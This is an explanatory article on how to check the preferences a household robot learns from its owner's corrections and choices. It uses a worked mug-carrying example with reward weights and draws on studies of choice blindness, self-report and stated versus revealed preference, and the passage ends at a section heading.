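# Verifying the unspoken preferences a household robot has learned

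## What the robot has learned and why asking does not settle it

A household robot can estimate how its owner likes a job done from what the owner does, such as pushing the robot's arm, demonstrating a task or choosing between two movements. Roboticists call this preference learning. Some of the preferences a robot learns this way are ones its owner has never put into words and could not. Verifying a learned preference means checking whether the owner actually has it. The usual method is to ask the owner, but this is a weak check.

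A robot arm carries a full mug of coffee across a table, past an open laptop. Its owner pushes the arm, and on the next trip pushes it again at about the same point. When a technician asks what is wrong, the owner can only say that it isn't right. After a week the pushes stop. The robot may have learned what the owner wants, or the owner may have tired of pushing.

The scene combines three tasks from a laboratory study. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) had ten people correct a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high above the table or took it over a laptop. The researchers could not directly observe what participants wanted, so they chose the right behaviour themselves, demonstrated it, and told people to push the robot towards it. This gave them a known correct answer, which nobody has for the owner at home.

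### Tacit, stated and revealed preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person ranks one thing above another. A stated preference is what the person says they want. A revealed preference is what their choices or actions imply they want, given assumptions about how they choose. These assumptions matter because an owner who pushes the robot away from a laptop may think it is too close to the laptop or moving too fast, or may just be reaching for a pen.

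A tacit preference shows in what a person does or chooses, but the person cannot state it accurately. They may not mention it at all, or they may misreport it, as people often do. For example, an owner may say that the robot's arm moves too fast, while every push they give it steers it away from the laptop.

An owner who gives no useful answer does not necessarily have a tacit preference, though, and whoever runs the check should first rule out simpler explanations, such as that nobody has asked. A preference that the owner can state accurately when asked is unspoken but not tacit. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes a system that questions people about choices their requests leave open, such as which drink to bring with a sandwich, and turns the answers into written rules. One user, asked about drinks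 with meals, replied "Cold, always." Rules of this kind raised the share of decisions that matched the user's preference from 50% to 83% on one test set and from 28% to 48% on a harder one.

Or the owner may have no preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that the person could close in exactly one way, by observation or reflection, from gaps they could close in several ways and gaps they cannot close at all. An answer already exists for the robot to match only in the first case. In the second, the owner may form a preference only when asked, and might have formed a different one if asked a different question on another day. An owner who is indifferent between two paths a centimetre apart may still care a great deal about twenty centimetres. The encyclopedia gives a similar example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain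 of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anybody can taste it between the first and the last.

Finally, the owner may know the preference but decline to discuss it. Someone with a tremor might want the mug set down well away from the edge and not care to explain why. The owner's choices follow a steady pattern, as they do with a tacit preference, but the remedy is privacy or tact, not better questions. A technician who mistakes reticence for inability will also explain to the owner something the owner already knew.

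### How much of a preference fits into words

The best measurement of preferences that people can't put into words comes from judgments of writing. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts, including jokes, short stories, academic papers and computer code. They used existing verdicts, such as votes, prizes and acceptances, rather than asking people for their opinions. They split what those verdicts rewarded into a verifiable part, which a computer program can check; an articulable part, which a written criterion can capture; a remainder, which they treat as possibly tacit; and a term for noise and personal taste.

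To measure the remainder, the researchers built predictors that used different information. One used only programs and written criteria, with a language model scoring each text against the criteria. Another also learned directly from the texts and the verdicts. For reader votes on short stories, the criteria-based predictor ranked the preferred story higher 66.5% of the time, and the fuller predictor did so 79.2% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so the criteria-based predictor achieved 16.5 points of the fuller predictor's 29.2-point gain over chance, or about 57%. Adding more criteria did not close the gap. Going from 8 to 144 criteria raised accuracy only from 60.7% to 66.5%, and the researchers' extrapolation levelled off at 66.8%. Across whole fields, the articulable share was at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review.

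The three-way split also applies to the mug. A program can check that the mug never tilts by more than five degrees. "Keep it away from my laptop" is a criterion in words. Anything else that predicts the owner's pushes, once both of these are accounted for, is a candidate for the tacit part. When Spangher and colleagues had each predictor pick its favourite from a pool of texts, the fuller predictor's favourite stood at about the 70th percentile of the criteria-based ranking, while the criteria-based favourite reached only about the 60th percentile of the fuller predictor's ranking. Choosing by what people can articulate loses some of what they like, so a robot that optimises only its owner's instructions may miss some of the owner's preferences.

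The percentages do not carry over to a household robot, and the difference between mugs and short stories is only part of the reason. The remainder in this study is preference that many readers share. One person's own taste, which the robot needs to learn, is counted as noise. "Articulable" also covers any criterion a language model could apply, even one the person judging could not have produced, so an owner may be unable to state a preference that counts as articulable. Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the remainder is tacit knowledge as a person holds it, and they did not separate bodily know-how from the social kind. For movement, bodily know-how may be the larger part. Nobody has yet published the equivalent figure for a robot arm.

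### Scoring a movement

A trajectory is the full path of the robot's movement through one task. A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory, and the mug example uses three, each running from 0 to 1:

- F1, closeness to the table (1 means the mug skims the surface)
- F2, distance from the laptop (1 means as far away as the table allows)
- F3, uprightness of the mug (1 means perfectly level)

The reward function is the robot's scoring rule for trajectories. Here it is a weighted sum:

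R = w1·F1 + w2·F2 + w3·F3

The weights w1, w2 and w3 set how much each feature counts. They are the learned preference, and the robot's only record of what its owner likes. The robot uses them to search for the trajectory with the highest score, then follows it.

Suppose the arm can move the mug directly over the corner of the laptop or take a detour around it that rises a little and tilts the mug slightly more.

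| Trajectory | F1, closeness to table | F2, distance from laptop | F3, uprightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Detour | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If the robot leaves the factory with weights of 1, 0 and 3, the laptop counts for nothing. The direct route scores 0.8 + 0 + 2.7 = 3.5 and the detour 0.6 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.0, so the arm goes over the laptop and the owner pushes it. Each push is a physical correction, meaning a push or pull during a task that changes what the robot is doing, and the robot uses it as evidence about the weights. Say that after several pushes the laptop weight has risen to 2:

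R(direct) = 1×0.8 + 2×0.2 + 3×0.9 = 3.9

R(detour) = 1×0.6 + 2×0.7 + 3×0.8 = 4.4

Now the detour wins, and the arm goes round without any help.

Using three features is a simplification for teaching, and research systems do the same arithmetic with more detail. Losey and colleagues compute the features at every step along the path and add them up. Merker, Walker and Bobu do the same in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026). They simulate a coffee-carrying arm with a fourth feature, distance from a person, and scatter objects on the table that should not matter, such as an apple and a fork. An earlier system, in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), used twenty numbers just to describe how the carried object relates to its surroundings. Six of them tracked how its height above the nearest surface varied over time, so the system could distinguish a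 mug that grazes the table's edge from one that rises smoothly over it.

Some newer robots have no such list. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes cloth-folding robots whose control networks turn camera images into movement. Researchers adapt these networks to a preferred way of folding with a few demonstrations. Such a network has no laptop weight to look up, so checks that read these weights apply only to the older design, while checks of the robot's behaviour apply to both.

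### The noisy choice model

To learn from people, a robot needs an assumption about how their behaviour relates to their preferences. Perfect consistency would be a bad one. The usual choice is the noisy choice model: people usually pick the better option, and err more often when the options are close. It is easiest to see with a comparison question, which shows the owner two robot behaviours and asks which is better. Merker and colleagues use the standard form, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

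P(owner picks detour) = exp(R(detour)) / [exp(R(detour)) + exp(R(direct))]

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. With 4.4 against 3.9 the difference is 0.5, so the probability of choosing the higher-scoring route is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.62. An owner whose true weights are 1, 2 and 3 would therefore pick the direct route 38% of the time. If the owner answers the same question twice, independently, the two answers agree only 53% of the time. A person's self-consistency is how often they give the same answer to a repeated question, and for close options it can be low even when the preference behind the answers is real.

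One answer is therefore weak evidence. Suppose the technician thinks the owner's laptop weight is equally likely to be 2 or 0. If it is 2, the owner would pick the detour 62% of the time. If it is 0, the direct route scores 0.5 higher, and the owner would pick the detour 38% of the time. Seeing the owner pick the detour therefore moves the technician's odds only from even to about 62 to 38 in favor of a weight of 2.

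The formula's predictions also depend on the overall size of the weights. Doubling all three weights changes no ranking, but it raises the 62% to 73% because larger weights represent a more decisive owner. Merker and colleagues cap the overall size of the weights and use a separate multiplier, usually written β, for how decisive people's choices are. In the calculation above, β is 1.

The model's weakness is that it treats mistakes as random, whereas people also make mistakes in a consistent direction, for example by not looking. If the same owner watches only the mug and ignores the laptop, only uprightness affects the choice. The direct route then scores 2.7 to the detour's 2.4, and the chance of picking the detour drops from 62% to 43%. Repeating the question will not average out this error. Merker and colleagues address it by giving each feature its own β, which they set to zero when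 they expect the person to overlook that feature. This works if they guess correctly what the person is looking at.

### Why a default setting will not do

The evidence on household tasks is thin, but it suggests that people don't mostly want the same thing. If they did, a manufacturer could sensibly skip such noisy learning and ship every robot with one well-chosen set of weights.

Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, interviewed five adults between 65 and 85 about 74 to 85 household tasks each, covering 173 different tasks in all. The options for each task were for the robot to do it now, do it later, remind the person, or leave it alone. The researchers measured agreement between each pair of people with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree on everything. The average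 was 0.23. If chance alone would make two people agree on 35% of tasks, for instance, a kappa of 0.23 means they actually agree on 50%. When asked about cake batter, one participant trusted the robot to follow a recipe, while another, who was particular about cooking, wanted it to keep out.

The study also shows how a bad default leads to mistakes. For comparison, Patel and Chernova tested a system that applied rules from a person's earlier answers and defaulted to "do it now" when no rule fitted. Most of that system's errors were things the person had wanted the robot not to do. Writing the preferences out by hand looks no better, since it would have taken an average of 76.5 rules for every 100 scenarios.

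That sample of five people was very small, and they were answering questions about who should do a job and when, not how the robot's arm should move. *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration* (Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera, 2026) provides more direct evidence on movement. Users demonstrated household tasks, such as putting a dish into a dishwasher or closing its door, and then adjusted the robot's version to their liking. A first study gave 10 people a limited set of options, and a second let 20 people explore the possible trade-offs more freely. Preferences differed between users and between tasks for the same user, most clearly in how smooth the movement should be. So a robot that has correctly learned a user's preferences for one task may still get the next task wrong.

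People tended to want smooth motion and, according to a news release from the study's publisher, ELSP, wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved themselves. Smoothness is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the same finding weakens the case for another popular default, copying the human. The researchers found no overall preference for human-like movement and concluded that people do not demonstrate what they prefer. *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), by contrast, reports that 21 people who had judged a robot's handwriting movements said they preferred human-like behaviour, with an average rating of 3.76 out of 5. The people and the task were different, so the results do not strictly conflict. Still, a designer who relied on the questionnaire would build a different robot from a designer who relied on what people chose.

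Sorting customers into groups doesn't easily solve the problem either. *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) reports a web experiment with 930 participants in which neither gender nor education influenced how large a range of movement people preferred. The study concerned industrial robots, and other traits may matter for other aspects of movement. But nothing suggests that an owner's personal details would reveal the right laptop weight in the mug example, so the robot has to learn it from the owner, and somebody then has to check what it learned.

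### What a yes leaves open

In the earlier example, the owner's robot arm now takes the detour. When the technician asks whether the robot has got it right, the owner says yes, and the answer is sincere and correct. But with the other two weights at 1 and 3, the detour beats the direct route whenever the laptop weight is above 1, so weights of 2 and 5 would both pass this check.

The two weights lead to different choices on a more cluttered table, where the only way round the laptop forces the arm to tip the mug, and the detour's uprightness falls from 0.8 to 0.4. With a laptop weight of 2, the direct route scores 3.9 and the detour 3.2. With a weight of 5, the detour scores 5.3 and the direct route 4.5, so the robot pours coffee on the table to keep its distance from the laptop. If the owner's true weight is 2, that choice scores 0.7 less than the best one available. Researchers call this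 shortfall, scored by the person's true preference, regret. The owner answered yes truthfully, but only about one table. A harder test would have the robot predict held-out choices, which are choices the owner has made that were not used in training.

Wrong weights are only one of the ways in which a learned preference can fail:

- The weights can be wrong, so that the robot attends to the right things in the wrong proportions.
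- A feature can be missing, so that the owner cares about something the reward function has no way to express, such as the whine of the arm's motor, and no choice of weights will fix it.
- The preference can be right only in the training situation, as when the laptop always stood beside an apple and the robot learned to avoid the apple.
- The preference can be right about behaviour but not about what is wanted, so that the robot correctly predicts what the owner will put up with.

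Merker and colleagues distinguish missing features from underspecified ones, which the robot can represent but the user's input has barely covered so far. For example, an owner may have concentrated on the laptop and never shown how close the mug may come to their own face. More input can fix an underspecified feature, but a missing one requires a change to the robot. In Patel and Chernova's study, one person was happy for the robot to pour oil into a pan on the stove but never wanted it to turn the stove on. Their system recorded that a task involved a stove, but not what part the stove played, so it could not always tell such cases apart.

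Economists have long studied the gap between what people do and what they want. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) contrasts revealed preferences with normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. It lists five things that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose effects are spread over time. The owner of a new robot arm has little experience of living with one and is judging a complicated movement. Once the owner stops pushing the arm, the choice is also passive.

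## What people can and cannot report about what they want

The owner in the mug example gave a true answer that covered only one table. People also give sincere but wrong answers about their own preferences, and researchers have found this with driving, jam, photographs and written text. Most of this evidence comes from outside the home, so applying it to a household robot takes some inference. It still helps a verifier, because people answer some questions about what they want much better than others.

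### Recognising one's own way of doing things

An owner who wants the robot to "do it the way I do it" is claiming to know how they do it and to want to watch someone else do the same. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested both claims with cars. Fifteen students drove a simulator along a 9.6-mile route with slow traffic, traffic lights and turns. In a later session, they rode as passengers through four test tasks, each driven in four styles: a replay of their own driving, another participant's driving, and an aggressive and a defensive style recorded by the researchers.

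The researchers did not tell the students that one of the driving styles was their own. In a pilot, some people had recognised their own driving from the simulator's quirks, such as an oversensitive steering wheel, so the researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the tasks and smoothed the steering. For each task, the students used seven-point scales to rate, among other things, how much they would want each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving.

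The researchers then gave each style a defensiveness score, based on measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed into a turn. The scores for the style people preferred and the style they believed was their own had a correlation of .86, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation between the scores for the style they believed was their own and their actual style was only .40. On each task, between 46% and 67% of participants failed to pick out their own driving. Random guessing among the four styles would fail 75% of the time, so participants did better than chance, but not by much. One participant, riding in a replay of their own lane change, said "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

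Overall, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own. Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. If the same is true of robot arms, a technician who takes "the way I do it" literally by copying the owner's demonstration may produce a movement that the owner likes less and may not recognise as their own.

The study has several weaknesses. The sample was small and mostly aged 18 to 24, and the 60 or so data points behind each correlation came from the same 15 people. The preference for defensive driving was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one of the others people on average preferred something more aggressive than their own driving. Participants also rated similarity and preference in the same interview, so they may have rated a ride as similar to their own driving because they liked it. That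 would help explain both the high correlation and the low one, and it would mean that asking "is this how you would do it?" partly measures whether people like the ride.

Later work supports the finding about preference, with some exceptions. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a moving simulator. Of 42 participants, 10 dropped out with motion sickness. The researchers secretly recorded how the other 32 steered along a winding rural road, then had the simulator drive them along it in four styles. Average satisfaction, out of ten, was 8.3 for a passive style, 7.9 for one that kept to the middle of the lane, 7.0 for a replay of the person's own steering and 5.7 for a sporty style. The computer controlled the speed throughout, so the result is about steering. Half the participants had never used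 a driving simulator, and the replay may have scored lower because it reproduced any clumsiness with the equipment.

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, regard it as an open question whether drivers prefer a driving style like their own. They cite two studies in which drivers did and two in which drivers preferred a more defensive style. *MAVERIC* (2023) cites earlier work in which aggressive drivers had the stronger preference for defensive driving. Whatever drivers prefer on average, it isn't safe to assume that a particular person wants a car to drive the way they do. Hertel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about household chores.

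People also rate themselves on their own scales. *100 Drivers, 2200 km* (2024) compared drivers' ratings of their own style with experts' ratings of them. In the city, about half the drivers rated themselves "a little bit aggressive", while the experts' ratings roughly followed a bell curve. Most drivers rated themselves as more aggressive on the motorway than in the city, but the experts' ratings hardly changed. The experts were comparing drivers with one another, whereas the drivers were comparing their own motorway and city driving. An owner who says the robot's arm is "a bit fast" is also comparing it with something, perhaps their own hand or last week's setting, and the technician needs to find out what that is.

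### Describing a preference against showing it

People who misjudge their own style might still write useful instructions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) directly compared stating preferences with showing them through choices, in a study of 267 American adults. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, such as a certain sum against a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, with their own earlier choices on the screen as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices, which were used to judge the agents' choices. Part of their pay depended on how well the agents chose, so they had a reason to write carefully.

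The researchers gave one copy of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, the person's first 13 choices and gave another copy the person's written instructions. The copy with the choices correctly predicted 74% of the new choices, and the copy with the instructions predicted 71%. The gap is statistically significant but small, at less than half a question per person out of 13. An agent that knew nothing about the person scored 65%, partly because some lotteries are better for almost anyone, so the choices added nine percentage points and the instructions added six.

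| What the AI agent received | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The third row helps explain the gap. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, an agent reading them did about as well as one that saw the choices themselves. So these preferences could be put into words, but the participants' own instructions didn't capture them as well. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. Having an AI write the description doesn't guarantee improvement, though. When another model, GPT-5.4, both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, the descriptions scored only 71%.

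Individuals differed widely from the average. Choices were the better guide for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. The gap in accuracy was close to zero for people whose choices fitted expected utility theory, the standard account in which people weigh each payoff by its probability. Participants could depart from that theory in up to four ways, and each departure lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who depart from the theory may have more complicated preferences, which take more words to describe. If so, the owners who most need a careful check of what the robot has learned may also give the least helpful descriptions of what they want.

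People could not tell which group they were in. Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not reliably different from chance. Asking owners is therefore a poor way to decide whether the robot should go by their words or their behaviour.

These results don't show that instructions are useless for chores. The lotteries showed their odds and payoffs on the screen, while a mug's path has to be watched, so the three-point gap could grow, vanish or reverse for chores. Participants also wrote their instructions only once, with nobody to ask them what they meant. Conversation may do better, as it did for the drinks preferences described earlier. The scoring also favours choices, because someone who wrote "avoid gambles" and then gambled is counted as having described themselves badly, when they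 may have chosen badly.

### Rules written before anyone knows their cost

A person's description of what they want can also fail because they have not seen what it leads to. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, asked 31 people to draw traffic rules for a transport robot on a map of a simulated industrial site. They could mark one-way and two-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. Participants drew 21 rules on average, and one drew 38.

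The researchers then showed each person pairs of routes for the same delivery, up to 20 times. One was the best route so far, which at first obeyed every rule, and the other was an alternative that could break some rules to save time. The screen gave both travel times, listed the broken rules and highlighted them on the map. All but one participant accepted at least one alternative. On average, participants accepted the alternative in 44% of comparisons, and they gave up the original route at some point on 62% of the delivery tasks they saw. Deliveries took on average 1.81 times as long under the original rules as they would have with no rules, and 1.55 times as long after the revisions.

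These people may well have wanted the robot kept out of a busy corridor, as they reported, but they had set the rule without knowing how long the detour would take. In the mug example, the technician can learn from "keep it away from my laptop" that the second feature matters and in which direction, but not how large its weight is. The size of that weight determined whether the coffee spilled on the cluttered table.

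The study may overstate how readily people give up their rules. It displayed travel time prominently, which could have encouraged participants to care about it, and none of them had to share a corridor with the robot. Most were connected with a university engineering faculty.

In the same study, participants rated at each stage, from 1 to 10, how well they had specified the robot's behaviour. The averages stayed between 7.5 and 7.9, even though the revisions cut delivery times by 14%. A technician who relied on the satisfaction score after the first stage would have approved rules that the same people were about to change. Experience may help, however. People who drew more rules generally accepted more alternatives, but that pattern disappeared among the 10 participants who had used the system once before. Wilde and colleagues think these users had a better idea of what their rules would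 do.

### Choice blindness

The errors so far have concerned general descriptions, such as a style or a rule, but people can also be wrong about a choice they made a few seconds ago. Psychologists test this by secretly swapping the outcome. In the mug example, the owner would watch two recorded trips and pick the detour. The technician would then play back the direct route, present it as the one the owner picked, and ask what was good about it. If the owner explained why the direct route was better, the swap would have gone undetected. Researchers call this choice blindness. A team led by Petter Johansson and Lars Hall first reported it in 2005, using photographs of faces and a card trick, and its participants caught no more than 26% of the swaps.

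The same group took the method to a Swedish supermarket. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked 180 shoppers to taste two jams and smell two teas, and to say which of each pair they preferred. Each jar was two jars glued together at the base, with a lid at each end and a different product in each half. An experimenter turned the jars over while putting them down, so a shopper who asked for more of the preferred jam got the other one. Shoppers objected straight away to about 14% of the swaps. The total rose to about a third when the researchers included swaps that shoppers later said they had noticed, and those where shoppers only remarked that the sample now seemed stronger or sweeter. Even for very different flavours, such as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, shoppers detected no more than half of the swaps.

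Shoppers who missed a swap were about as confident in their choice as shoppers whose products were not swapped, at around 8 out of 10. Half of the shoppers expected to take their chosen product home, but this did not help them notice swaps. With tea, they detected 20% of swaps, while the others detected 46%. With jam, the expectation made no difference.

Steenfeldt-Kristensen and Thornton (2013) used objects that people handled, which are a little closer to robot arms than jam and tea are. Forty participants put their hands into a closed box and spent ten seconds feeling two everyday items, such as two keys or two spoons. After they chose one, a silent turntable switched the items. Participants detected 22% of the swaps when the items were similar and 70% when they were clearly different. On this evidence, an owner would probably notice if a technician swapped in a trip that had soaked the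 laptop, but could easily miss a swap between two paths a few centimetres apart. In the later stages of learning, most of the open questions are about differences of that size.

The highest failure rate comes from a task much like the comparison questions used to train robots. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited online read pairs of AI-written answers and pick the better one, a common way of collecting preferences for training language models. On 4 of each person's 20 trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One called an answer they had just rejected "specific and accurate".

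Swaps were easy to miss because the text was unfamiliar, little depended on the choice, and the page showed only one of the two answers. Participants' choices also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. For many of the pairs, they may have barely preferred one answer and so had little reason to object when shown the other.

Accepting a swapped outcome can also change what a person chooses later. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs, had their chosen face swapped for the rejected one in three of them, and then chose from all the pairs again. They picked the same face 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap and 56.6% of the time after a swap. When they had not detected the swap, they picked the same face only 43.8% of the time, so more than half the time they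 chose the face they had originally rejected.

That last figure needs some care, because people with weak preferences are probably more likely both to miss a swap and to change their minds. The drop from 93.3% to 56.6% doesn't have this problem, since the researchers assigned the swaps at random and counted all of them, detected or not. Both rounds were part of the same experiment, so the result doesn't show how long the change lasts. Still, a verifier should have the owner make test choices before hearing what the robot has concluded. If the technician announces that the owner prefers the detour and then asks which route they like, the announcement may produce the answer.

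### Whether people notice and say nothing

Researchers have found low rates of objection to swaps with many kinds of material. Few dispute this finding, but there is disagreement about what the silence means. In everyday life people notice when a waiter brings the wrong dish, and Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants in these experiments also notice the swap but don't say so.

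They tested this with 41 people, who each chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs in 30 trials. In eight of those trials, the computer then displayed the wrong photograph for five seconds while a camera measured the participant's pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick, gave participants a sheet showing every pair, and asked them to mark the ones the computer had swapped.

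During the experiment, participants objected to 56% of the swaps. They later correctly marked 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Ten people never objected, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Participants' pupils also widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, whether or not the person objected. Nine of the ten silent participants said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of those who had objected to only some of the swaps said they had at first blamed a mistaken key press or a software fault.

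The case is strong for colour photographs and much weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people saw black-and-white portraits like those in the original research, and later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. They marked about 5.4 of the 30 pairs on average, and marking that many at random would have caught 18%. For the photographs, people identified 83%, when random marking would have caught 25%. The pupil results held up for faces, but a widened pupil shows that the person registered something, not necessarily that they knew the picture was wrong.

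Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that the memory test also has a flaw. People who know about the trick when they see both pictures again can partly work out which trials must have been swapped. They can also easily blame the computer for a wrong picture, an excuse that people tasting jam from a jar do not have. Grassi and colleagues expect that the supermarket shoppers also noticed more than they said, perhaps to avoid accusing a stranger of cheating, but the researchers did not test this.

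Wu's data fit a mixture of the two explanations. About 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine of them described the trick afterwards even though they had never objected to a swap. Wu argues that the distinction makes no difference to a training system, because someone who notices and stays silent leaves the same record as someone who never noticed. A robot's log also records the two cases identically.

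For a technician standing next to the owner, though, it matters whether the owner noticed the wrong clip. An owner who noticed can say so if the technician makes it easy. "The system sometimes plays back the wrong clip. Is this the one you picked?" makes it easy to object, whereas "Why did you pick this one?" encourages the owner to play along. An owner who did not notice has nothing to report, and the technician would have to show both clips again. Either owner may stay silent, so the technician cannot treat a lack of complaints as confirmation.

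### What happens when people give reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgments. Their work is the best-known evidence against relying on the answer when a technician asks someone why they want something. As Wu recounts it, they asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that did not exist.

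The experiment shows that people can be sincerely wrong about their reasons, but not how often they are. The stockings were identical, so people could choose between them only by irrelevant things such as position. Two routes for a mug differ in ways the owner can see, so the reason the owner gives may well be the real one. In choice blindness experiments, people also give fluent reasons for choices they never made. Grassi and colleagues again offer a less dramatic reading, since eight of their ten silent participants said they had given reasons for the pictures in front of them because they assumed the experiment required it. A convincing explanation may therefore come from somebody who is mistaken, playing along or right, and the technician cannot tell which from the explanation alone.

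Wilson and Jonathan Schooler went further in 1991, with evidence that analysing one's reasons can change the preference itself. When they had students rate strawberry jams, those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who just tasted and rated. Agreement with experts is an odd measure of a personal preference, because a student who disagrees with them may simply have different tastes. The result therefore does not prove, as people often claim, that too much thinking spoils a choice. A verifier would want to know whether the ratings students gave after analysis were worse at predicting what they went on to eat.

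Neither experiment is strong enough to justify banning questions about reasons. Both are decades old, and the dispute over choice blindness shows how much a second measurement can change a famous result in this area. They do justify recording the owner's choice before asking for the reason, which takes no extra effort. The reason can then suggest what to test without having influenced the choice. If the owner says that the direct route felt hurried, for example, the technician can show two trips that differ only in speed.

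### Which answers a verifier can use

The table sorts the things an owner might say about the mug robot by how much a verifier can build on them.

| What the owner says | What a verifier can do with it |
|---|---|
| "I prefer this trip to that one," straight after watching both | Count it as evidence about those two trips, allowing for noise |
| "At that corner I wanted it to slow down later" | Use it to interpret a push made at that corner, then test it |
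| "Keep it away from my laptop" | Accept the feature and the direction, and find the weight by showing what the rule costs |
| "I picked it because it was slower" | Treat it as a suggestion about which feature to test next |
| "That's just how I would do it" | Take it as a sign that the owner likes the movement, not that it resembles theirs |
| "Yes, that's the one I chose," or no comment | Give it little weight unless objecting was easy |
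| "It's about an eight out of ten" | Do not use it to approve the learned weights |

Direct comparisons come first because they require the least of the owner, who does not need to know their own style, foresee consequences or find the right words. But each answer is about particular options in a particular situation. Basu and colleagues found that the gap between people's own driving style and the one they preferred varied between driving tasks. They also note that participants could choose from only four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted.

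The second row is there because actions can also mislead. Schwager and colleagues describe a driver who pressed the accelerator four times while an assisted car was slowing for two successive speed limits. The recorded speed was a series of surges, which nobody would want a car to imitate. The driver noted that they would have preferred to slow down later and more smoothly, which explained the behaviour better than the recorded speed could. This is a single example, and no one checked whether the driver was right, but it suggests that comments about particular events are worth collecting alongside the pushes.

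An owner's confidence can help a technician decide which answers to follow up, provided the owner rates it before seeing the outcome. In the supermarket study, shoppers rated their confidence after tasting the jam they were given, and the ratings did not distinguish those who had missed a swap from those who had received what they chose. Grassi and colleagues asked for confidence immediately after the choice, before showing any outcome, and found that more confident people were more likely to object to a swap. A technician should therefore ask "how sure are you?" as soon as the owner has chosen, and treat the unsure answers as possible toss-ups.

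Prohibitions need separate treatment. Users in the transport-robot study gave up their rules while looking at a screen that highlighted the broken ones and showed the time saved. Their choices therefore don't show that people don't mean their rules, or that a robot may relax a rule whenever the owner's other choices seem to allow it. If a robot infers on its own that "never over the laptop" is negotiable, the owner hasn't agreed to that. The safer course is to treat a prohibition as binding until the owner has seen what breaking it would look like and has explicitly said yes.

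Finally, these experiments cast doubt on people's accounts of their own tastes, habits and reasons, but they did not test people's reports of plain facts about the household. If the owner says that the laptop belongs to their employer, or that a child sleeps in the next room until three, the technician has no better source. Facts like these can explain a pattern of pushes that no set of weights would explain.

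## Deciding what counts as correct

A technician needs a standard for what counts as correct, as well as carefully collected answers from the owner. The three main candidates are what the owner does when doing the job themselves, what the owner chooses after experiencing the options, and what the owner still endorses after living with the result. These can differ, so the technician has to choose one before testing. Otherwise, the technician can nearly always find a standard that the robot passes.

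Suppose an owner has always carried full mugs at chest height, for fear of catching one on something and spilling it. The technician has the robot carry one mug high across the table and another low, and the owner picks the low carry. A month later, the owner is still happy with the low carry when the table is clear. On working days, though, they have to move their papers out of the way first, and would rather the robot carried the mug high.

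| Standard | What the technician sees | Correct carry |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner does | The owner carries their own mugs at chest height | High |
| What the owner chooses after experiencing the options | The owner watches both carries and picks the low one | Low |
| What the owner endorses after living with the result | After a month, the owner wants the low carry only when the table is clear | Depends on the table |

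Suppose the two carries differ only in F1, closeness to the table, which is 0.2 for the high carry and 0.8 for the low one. An owner who wants mugs carried high has a negative weight on F1, say −1, and one who wants them carried low has a positive weight, say 1. A robot that always carries the mug low then has a regret of 0.6 by the first standard and zero by the second.

### For and against each standard

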